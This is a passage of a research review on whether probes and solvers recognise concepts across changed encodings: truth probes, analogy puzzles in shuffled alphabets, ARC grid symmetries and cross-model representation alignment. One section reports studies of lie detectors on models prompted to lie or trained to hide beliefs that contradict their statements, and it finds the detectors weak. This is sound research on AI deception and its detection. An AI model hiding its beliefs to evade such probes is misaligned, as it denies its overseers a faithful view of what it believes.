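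Poulis and colleagues traced this to the balance between Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a related model, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

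For simple facts, choosing a later layer removes much of the problem with negation, but it helps less when the model has to work out whether a statement is true. Probes for arithmetic, and for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, become accurate only in later layers. Probes also transferred much less well to statements that took several steps to check.

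### Rewording and translation

Unlike negation, paraphrasing and translation follow no simple rule, so researchers usually test for invariance by producing altered versions of a dataset. Bürger and colleagues translated 50 statements from each of their topics into German, along with the negations. Classifiers trained only on English did well on the German versions, and TTPD's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points.

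Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, got much less encouraging results from ten models in four families. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also trained a new probe on each altered dataset. If even the new probe does badly, true and false statements are no longer easy to separate in the activations, so better training data for the original probe would not have helped.

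On simple statements in their original wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as typos, punctuation or word order made the text less predictable to the model. Larger models were not reliably better, and the non-linear probe's score fell most steeply in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Negation did not affect the retrained non-linear probes, which suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probes rather than the models' representations.

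Translation did more damage than its effect on predictability would suggest. This seems to conflict with the German result, but the two studies used different statements, and a native speaker had checked the German translations. Haller and colleagues used machine translation, so errors in it may have contributed to the drop. When they asked the models directly whether each statement was true, the answers also became less accurate, so at least part of the loss may reflect the models' difficulty with the altered text, which no probe could correct.

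Probes that detect a model's own factual errors have done better across languages. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) cites a study from the same year that found strong transfer from English to French, Bangla and Amharic. The paper treats sentences that mix Hindi and English as a separate challenge, because the model has to process both languages at once.

Two recent tests of paraphrasing gave very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. On reworded questions, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing, even when the rewording only replaced individual words. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers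 had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen.

The second kind of rewording was much milder, since it only put phrases such as "Simply put" in front of an unchanged answer. The fine-tuning in the first study may also have tied the direction to the wording of particular questions, which would explain both the nearly perfect score and the collapse. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues lost about 0.10, which falls between these results. A claim that a probe is robust to paraphrasing therefore means little without a description of the paraphrases.

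More varied training data may help. Poulis and colleagues cite 2024 work in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, but generalised better when trained on more than 40 datasets. As with CLIP's captions, however, having many examples does not guarantee generalisation.

### Truth, belief and obedience

A probe that gives consistent results when a statement is reworded may still track whether the model believes the statement rather than whether it is true, because activations depend on what the model has learned. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested this by training probes on ordinary true and false statements and applying them to the models' own answers. The probes' scores helped predict whether a model would later retract an answer, which is some evidence that they tracked belief. Tracking belief is an advantage for lie detection, since a lie contradicts what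 the speaker believes.

Role-play makes belief harder to isolate. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a probe, based on the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, on models playing characters who deny facts. The probe scored 0.63, which the paper describes as close to chance. Taking the activations from the token that marks the end of the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the score to 0.90, so the information was available but the probe had been applied to the wrong token. The paper's most robust probe was also trained on questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer.

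*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why such examples matter. If a model follows its instructions in every training example, a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions call for. The probe can then fail in a new setting even though another linear probe could still read the truth from the same activations. This is a version of the Farquhar objection for labelled data, because a probe cannot tell apart two features that always agree during training.

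In the largest recent comparison, *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Both probes and a detector based on the models' output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, which judges a model's written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had verified the hidden beliefs by reading that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

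## A puzzle rewritten in new symbols

A sentence about the moon keeps its subject when it is translated. A puzzle can instead keep its rule while every symbol in it changes, so the concept to recognise is the rule, and the encoding is the set of symbols that express it.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a small, idealised setting for studying how people make analogies. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Now suppose the alphabet runs

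x y l k f w z b t n j r d m q s a u h e p c v i g o.

The same puzzle then looks like this:

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | abc → abd | ijk → ? | ijl |
| Shuffled | xyl → xyk | tnj → ? | tnr |

Each letter in the second row has the same place in the shuffled alphabet as the letter above it has in the ordinary one. Write A for the ordinary alphabet, x for the puzzle and π for the substitution that turns a into x, b into y and so on. A solver f that recognises the rule in any alphabet satisfies

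f(πx, πA) = π f(x, A).

This is the equivariance rule again, for a group with 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) members. The solver needs the alphabet as an input, because the example xyl → xyk doesn't show which letter follows j.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They used the ordinary alphabet and six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence or removing a repeated letter. On most kinds of problem, GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 university students. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training. They found that it did badly when they shuffled the alphabet or made the rule skip a letter.

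Researchers call such altered problems counterfactual tasks, a term from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 5 = 11. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered task as on the usual one. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but worse than on the originals.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with ten non-letter symbols, and included the new alphabet in every prompt. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% of the puzzles right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well in every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell when letters were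 reordered, and fell sharply again when symbols replaced them. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that the GPT models' accuracy in the ordinary alphabet was about 60%.

These puzzles have no single correct answer, so the scores depend on which answer the researchers preferred. If abcd changes to abce, someone who changes ijkl to ijke has followed a valid rule, "replace the last letter with e". When Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of answers marked wrong, 39% of the human ones followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The human scores therefore understate how often people found a rule that fits.

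### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' weakness was in counting. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in the list, and language models are known to count badly. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it often wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

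The code canonicalises each puzzle by replacing letters with their positions in the given alphabet, so xyl and abc both become 1, 2, 3 and every shuffled version of a puzzle becomes the same. The result shows that GPT-4 could apply the rule once it had the positions. It is weaker evidence about why GPT-4 failed without code, because the prompts also differed. Without code, GPT-4 had to answer with no explanation, while with code it could reason at length first. Lewis and Mitchell had also asked GPT-4 for the next letter in each altered alphabet, and it was right at least 99% of the time. But that check covered only single steps, and half of Webb and colleagues' problems required skipping a letter.

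In a second experiment relevant to the dispute, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), people and models filled in the missing digit in three-by-three grids. For example, if the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 followed by a blank, the answer is 6. Lewis and Mitchell altered these grids in two ways, by replacing the digits with symbols and by moving the blank away from the bottom right corner.

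| Solver | Digits | Symbols | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |

Replacing the digits with new symbols barely hurt performance. The symbol versions left out grids in which the digits rise or fall in steps, so the solver only had to tell which symbols were the same and never had to look up an order. This result fits Webb and colleagues' explanation, but the effect of moving the blank does not, because moving it requires no new order either and GPT-4 could always locate it when asked.

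People are less robust on harder puzzles. When the puzzles also required a second step, such as applying the rule to a reversed or doubled string, people averaged 36% accuracy across all alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 27%. People also did much worse on these puzzles with symbols than with letters.

Researchers have mostly given later models related tests rather than the same one. A review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), describes an experiment in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies between words and meaningless strings, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. On a text version of a standard non-verbal IQ test, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from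 86.6% to 17.0% when the researchers made the puzzles longer, widened the range of values and added simulated errors of perception. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The researchers made all three changes together, so the results do not show how much new symbols alone would matter.

### Nearly three million versions of one grid puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours.

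Rotations and reflections give 8 ways to lay out a square grid. If black stays fixed as the background, the other nine colours can change places in 9! = 362,880 ways. Together that makes

8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040

re-encodings, which form a group. A puzzle that uses only four of the nine colours has fewer distinct versions, at most 8 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 24,192.

A re-encoding can preserve some rules but not others. In the table below, the rule about removing objects comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) and the others come from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025).

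| Rule | After a clockwise quarter-turn | After a half-turn | After swapping colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the big object and give it the colour of the scattered dots | Same | Same | Same |
| Remove the top and bottom objects | Remove the leftmost and rightmost objects | Same | Same |
| Shift objects right, except for their bottom and right edges | Shift objects down, except for their left and bottom edges | Shift objects left, except for their top and left edges | Same |
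| Extend the green line to the red one, turning at walls | Same | Same | Different colours |
| Colour the top box red, the right one green, the bottom one blue and the left one yellow | Different colour for each side | Different colour for each side | Different colour for each side |

The last rule belongs to puzzle 272f95fa, which Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes". After a clockwise quarter-turn, the red box is on the right and the yellow box is at the top.

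These puzzles remain solvable after a quarter-turn if the example grids turn with the test grid, because the examples then show the new rule. A solver should therefore be equivariant, so that turning the whole puzzle turns its answer. Even an equivariant solver can give the wrong answer if only the test grid is turned. A detector for the concept "top and bottom" should not be invariant under quarter-turns, or it would confuse top with right, as the digit detector confused 6 with 9.

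### Building the symmetries into a solver

Weight sharing can let a network apply a rule to symbols it has never seen. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained two small networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training numbers were all even, so the last digit was always 0. On odd numbers, the convolutional network was right every time, while the ordinary network was right 12% of the time because training had never changed the weights attached to the last digit. They also used convolution to teach a network to tell patterns like "ga ti ga" from patterns like "ga ti ti", even when the words were new. These patterns differ only in which words are the same, so renaming the words doesn't affect the distinction.

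Liao and Gu built a larger set of symmetries into CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, with the answer missing. Its design is equivariant to rotations, reflections, swaps of colours and changes in the order of the examples, but they note that some layers break certain geometric symmetries to give the network particular abilities.

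CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. The network turns a set of random numbers z into all the grids of the puzzle, including the missing one. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution from which z comes, a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, to minimise

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(output, known grids).

The first term measures how much puzzle-specific information z carries, as the distance of its distribution from standard noise. The second measures the extra information needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The missing grid does not appear in the second term, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the shortest description of the known grids. Following Occam's razor, Liao and Gu expect this description to contain the correct answer.

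The symmetries make descriptions shorter. By default, the network gives equal probability to all re-encoded versions of a puzzle. If the puzzle favours a direction or a colour, z must encode that preference, which adds to the first term. In "Color the Boxes", z stored the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table that matches colours to directions. For a rotated copy, z would need a table of the same size with different entries, so the rotated puzzle should be no harder.

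CompressARC trained for about 20 minutes on each puzzle and, with two guesses, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition, it ran on a single consumer graphics card and won third place among the paper awards. A standard image network trained only on the same puzzle's examples solved 0.75%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetries, because CompressARC also has a different loss and custom layers. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design those layers, so the layers reflect some knowledge of the benchmark. Systems trained on much more data score far higher. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in 2024, although on a different set of test puzzles.

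### Voting over transformed copies

Other ARC systems add the symmetry from outside. They give a solver several rotated or recoloured copies of a puzzle, undo the transformation on each answer, and take a vote. If the vote covers the whole group, the final answer is

F(x) = the most common value of g⁻¹f(gx) over all g.

Transforming the puzzle by h reorders the terms, as it does when averaging scores over an orbit, and also transforms each answer by h, but changes nothing else. So, apart from ties, F(hx) = hF(x) for any solver f.

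A vote over all 2,903,040 versions would take too long, so these systems vote over a sample, which makes the guarantee only approximate. Tahmasebi and Weber's result for averages suggests that a modest sample may be enough, since the natural logarithm of 2,903,040 is only about 15.

Voting suits ARC because an answer is correct only if every cell matches. Correct answers to different copies of a puzzle become the same grid once the transformations are undone, while mistakes tend to differ. Voting also penalises some shortcuts, because a solver that relies on the numbers that stand for colours will change its answer when the colours swap places. But if the solver makes the same mistake on most copies, the vote returns that mistake.

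CompressARC needs only one run, but it requires every layer to be designed around the symmetries. Voting works with any existing solver but needs one run per transformed copy. A solver can also be trained on the transformed copies, which is a form of data augmentation. The top program in the 2024 ARC competition combined a fine-tuned language model with extensive augmentation and further training on the test puzzles, and scored about 54%.

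### The same puzzles as text and as images

Neither approach covers every change of encoding. A puzzle can also be presented as an image, or as text in which punctuation marks replace the usual digits for colours. Beger and colleagues tested both changes, and for images they used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

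| Solver | Text | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Humans | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The human figure counts only first attempts. Progress on the text version had been fast, given that *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported 25% accuracy for GPT-4.

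The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. For the puzzle in which the top and bottom objects disappear, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid, and it would fail if someone renumbered the colours. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. People saw the puzzles as images, so they had no colour numbers to exploit.

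With images, the models found the right rule more often than the right answer. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but a correct grid for 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. The low image scores therefore partly reflect trouble reading and drawing grids, and understate how often the models recognised the rule.

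Replacing digits with punctuation marks is a simpler test, because the input remains text and the layout doesn't change. Beger and colleagues replaced 0 with !, 1 with ? and so on, and ran GPT-5.2, since superseded, twice on each set of puzzles. Its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with punctuation. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. They suggest that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the digits, but call the experiment preliminary. The model may also have had more trouble reading rows of punctuation. Still, it kept about four fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its performance there did not depend on the digits.

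You can't see such a drop in an ordinary ARC score, because ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition, gives every model the same digits. Reasoning models now exceed human performance on ARC-AGI-1, where the average person gets 76% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but two models with the same high score could respond very differently to new symbols. The second collection, ARC-AGI-2, doesn't test this either, because it has harder rules in the same encoding. The survey found that all seven systems tested on both collections did worse on ARC-AGI-2, but the average person's score also falls, to 60%.

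There is some evidence that models represent parts of a rule in a general way. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and examined how models represent them internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, clustered together even when their scenes and exact rules differed. They clustered much less by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". A detector for "move an object" may therefore be easier to find in these models than one for "inside". However, the models did not apply the rules consistently. The best one averaged 63% over all test grids, but no model solved all ten grids of a puzzle more than 24% of the time.

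### When people carry a relation over

People, too, recognise some re-encoded patterns only with help. In online experiments, participants learned to sort sequences of four stimuli into three categories. The stimuli were positions on the screen for one group, and shapes that varied in colour and spikiness or sounds that varied in two ways for the others. The stimuli formed a four-by-four arrangement, and each category was a pattern of steps through it, such as up and right, then left, then down and right. For the shapes, "right" might mean a change of colour and "up" a change in spikiness. Every sequence began at a random point, so participants had to recognise the pattern wherever it started.

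The experimenters then rotated the steps, so that a step up became a step sideways. Among participants who weren't guessing, 35 of the 41 who saw sequences of positions carried the categories over to the rotated versions, compared with none of the 38 who saw shapes and none of the 26 who heard sounds. The shape and sound groups had followed only one feature, such as spikiness, which was enough to classify the training examples but not the rotated ones.

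In a second experiment, participants first practised with positions and learned which screen position went with each shape or sound. The next day, they could also recognise rotated patterns in the shapes and sounds. The learned positions may have helped much as code helped GPT-4, by turning unfamiliar values into an encoding in which participants could already apply the rule.

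## One concept inside two different networks

A truth probe fitted to one language model will usually fail in another, even if the second model separates true statements from false ones just as well, because the two models represent the concept in different coordinates. A solver of letter-string puzzles is given the new alphabet with the puzzle, but nobody supplies an equivalent key for the numbers inside a neural network.

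### Why the coordinates differ

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σₖ a[k] max(0, w[k]·x + b[k]),

where k runs over the hidden units. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so two units can change places, along with their weights, without changing the function. Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them give the same outputs. Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which unit ends up responding to dogs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite evidence that separately trained networks with the same design often reach the same region of possible weights, apart from the order of their units.

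Embedding spaces, in which a network represents each input as a vector, can also differ by a rotation. CLIP's training loss, for example, depends on an image vector u and a caption vector v only through the product u·v. Rotating every vector in the same way leaves all these products unchanged, so the loss is the same for every orientation. A hidden layer that sets negative numbers to zero can't be rotated as freely, because it applies this step to each unit separately and a rotation mixes the units.

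Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) show the effect in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* with an autoencoder that compresses each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. They trained it several times from different random starts and plotted the pairs of numbers. The distances between digits were about the same each time, but the coordinates differed.

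A linear probe trained on one network will not reliably detect the same concept in a second network whose activation space is rotated. Suppose the probe has weights w = (1, 0) and the first network's activation for a dog is x = (1, 0), so w·x = 1. If the rotation is 90 degrees, the same dog's activation in the second network is (0, 1) and the probe outputs 0. A probe rotated by the same angle has weights (0, 1) and outputs 1 again. In general, (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for any rotation R, so a probe can still detect the concept if someone can work out R.

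### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Moschella and colleagues found a way to avoid working out R. They choose a set of anchors, which are items that both networks process, and describe every other item by how similar it is to each anchor. If e(x) is the embedding of item x and a₁ to aₘ are the anchors, the relative representation is

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ))].

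The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them, which a rotation preserves. The table shows the effect of applying the same change to one item and one anchor.

| Change | Item | Anchor | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Turn by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Exchange the coordinates | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
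| Double both coordinates | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.6 |
| Double only the first coordinate | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.83 |
| Add 1 to the first coordinate | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.89 |

A detector that takes r(x) as its input is therefore invariant to rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the embedding space, and to reordering its units. This symmetry is built in and holds for any concept, just as weight sharing handles shifts of any pattern. Computing r(x) is also a form of canonicalisation.

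The method fails in the last two rows because moving the whole space and stretching one coordinate more than another both change the angles. Many networks have normalisation steps that keep their embeddings centred, which reduces the first problem, but nothing in the method corrects for uneven stretching.

Using too few anchors loses information. The vectors (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) both have a cosine of 0.6 with the anchor (0.6, 0.8), so a detector with only this anchor could not distinguish them. A second anchor at (0, 1) separates them, with cosines of 0 and 0.96.

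In one test, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on an English-language model's activations to tell positive from negative product reviews. They then connected it to separate models for Spanish, French and Japanese without further training. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

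| Language model | Ordinary activations | Relative representations |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

With ordinary activations, the classifier did no better than guessing in the other languages. With relative representations, it kept most of its accuracy in Spanish and French, but much less in Japanese. Sentence pairs from Wikipedia also worked as anchors in place of reviews.

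Results were weaker for images. Classifiers that sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories scored between 73 and 82 with the vision network they were trained on, but only between 31 and 62 with a different one. If the spaces had differed only by a rotation, the scores would not have fallen. A shortage of anchors probably caused part of the drop, because the drop was largest for classifiers trained on the only network with more dimensions than there were anchors.

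### Translating without paired examples

Anchors require running the same items, or translations of them, through both networks. Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of text embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. The attacker knows, for example, that the texts are in English, and can run a different embedding model on other texts.

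A triangle shows why translation without paired examples might be possible. Suppose three points form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in one space, and another three form the same triangle in a second space. The side lengths determine which corners match. If the triangles were equilateral, six matchings would fit equally well. Unpaired translation therefore requires the embeddings to form an irregular shape that is nearly the same in both models.

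Their method, vec2vec, trains a neural network to find the match. An adapter A₁ takes an embedding from the first space into a shared space, a common network T processes it, and a second adapter B₂ takes the result into the second space:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))).

A similar function F₂ translates in the other direction. Training imposes four requirements:

1. An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own space should come back nearly unchanged.
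2. Translating an embedding into the other space and back should also return it, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
3. A discriminator, a separate network trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail. The same applies to embeddings from the two sources inside the shared space.
4. The similarities between pairs of translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

Translating there and back is not enough by itself, because a translator that exchanged dogs and cats in both directions would also return every vector to its starting point. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the second requirement, the fourth requirement, or the discriminator in the shared space, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%.

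The translators were trained on a million embeddings from each model, with different passages of Wikipedia-based text used for each. The test was whether each translated vector was closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to any of its embeddings of other texts. The table covers pairs of models built on different base networks.

| Test | Number of candidates | Correct text ranked first |
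|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Text like the training data, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is striking because the untranslated vectors of these models had a cosine of about 0 and almost never matched. After translation, the average cosine for these pairs was between 0.74 and 0.87. The other rows show how much performance depends on the type of text and the models. CLIP's text encoder learned from images as well as text, which may have given its space a different shape.

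Training is also unreliable. For a pair of models with different base networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair with the same base network. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Reducing the number of embeddings from the first model from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy for one pair only from 92% to 81%, but with 10,000 embeddings accuracy was 1%.

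### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Jha and colleagues based their method on a wider conjecture by Huh and colleagues that neural networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Huh and colleagues named it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same events, and larger models recover more of those events.

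To test this, they measured whether two models agree about which items are similar. For each item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in both models, N₁(i) and N₂(i), and computed

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items and the vertical bars count the neighbours that the two sets share. Suppose k is 10 and one of the items is a photograph of a lighthouse with its caption. If the ten nearest photographs in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model have three items in common, the lighthouse contributes 0.3. The score does not need the coordinates to match, because a rotation leaves every item's neighbours the same.

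Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though neither kind had been trained on the other's data. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and larger models are more likely to find one that works for all the tasks. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they grow, which further narrows the range of representations they learn. Huh and colleagues add that a model of touch and a model of vision may never converge completely, because touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

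Current models may agree simply because they learn from photographs that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write, often from overlapping collections. In that case, their agreement would be weak evidence about a model trained on other data, such as measurements from a particle detector.

Others object that the hypothesis is imprecise. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence "up to some transform" and notes that different methods allow different transforms, such as rotation or scaling. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds of data have similar structure, but argues that representations can't converge to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not a representation.

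### What survives calibration

A similarity score can increase with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, the first of which is width. Suppose two models each assign 1,000 random numbers to each of 1,024 items. Each column in the first model's table of numbers will have a small accidental covariance with each column in the second's. The squares of these covariances average 1/1,023, so across a million pairs of columns they add up to about 978 instead of 0. A popular measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) rescales this kind of total, which leaves a false baseline that grows with the ratio of dimensions to items.

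The second cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models give 576 chances for a high score, and deeper models give more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items in one model, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

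max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. Shared-neighbour scores need little correction for width because the expected overlap on random data is the same however many dimensions the models have. For ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

They repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure that compares the overall shape of two spaces, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis,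 since models that agreed on the whole geometry would have to agree on neighbours too.

A similar problem has come up in comparisons between models and brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, finds that larger language models tend to match brain activity better. However, it cites one study in which this advantage shrank or reversed after correction for the number of dimensions.

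*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that Gröger's team changed two things at once. The measure of shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that the two models' trees share.

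After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally increased with model size. But the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so the two measures partly count the same thing. This may help explain the high rank correlation between their results (0.968), and it weakens the claim of global agreement.

You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link counted with weight

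exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance.

| Tolerance t | Weight if one distance is 10% longer | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, and the strictest row requires almost identical distances. The percentages are roughly what would be expected if shared links differed in length by about 17% on average. You and colleagues give more weight to the trend, because the advantage of larger models also shrank with the tolerance, for both neighbours and tree links. Both groups thus agree that models share relations between items much more than exact distances, but they disagree about whether the shared relations extend beyond small neighbourhoods.

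These findings are compatible with the success of vec2vec, which mostly translated between text models with similar purposes. A probe might still transfer from a language model to a vision model. CKA changes when one space is stretched relative to the other, but a learned linear map can undo the stretch. A probe also needs only one direction to match, whereas these measures compare the whole space.

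### Similar structure and what it represents

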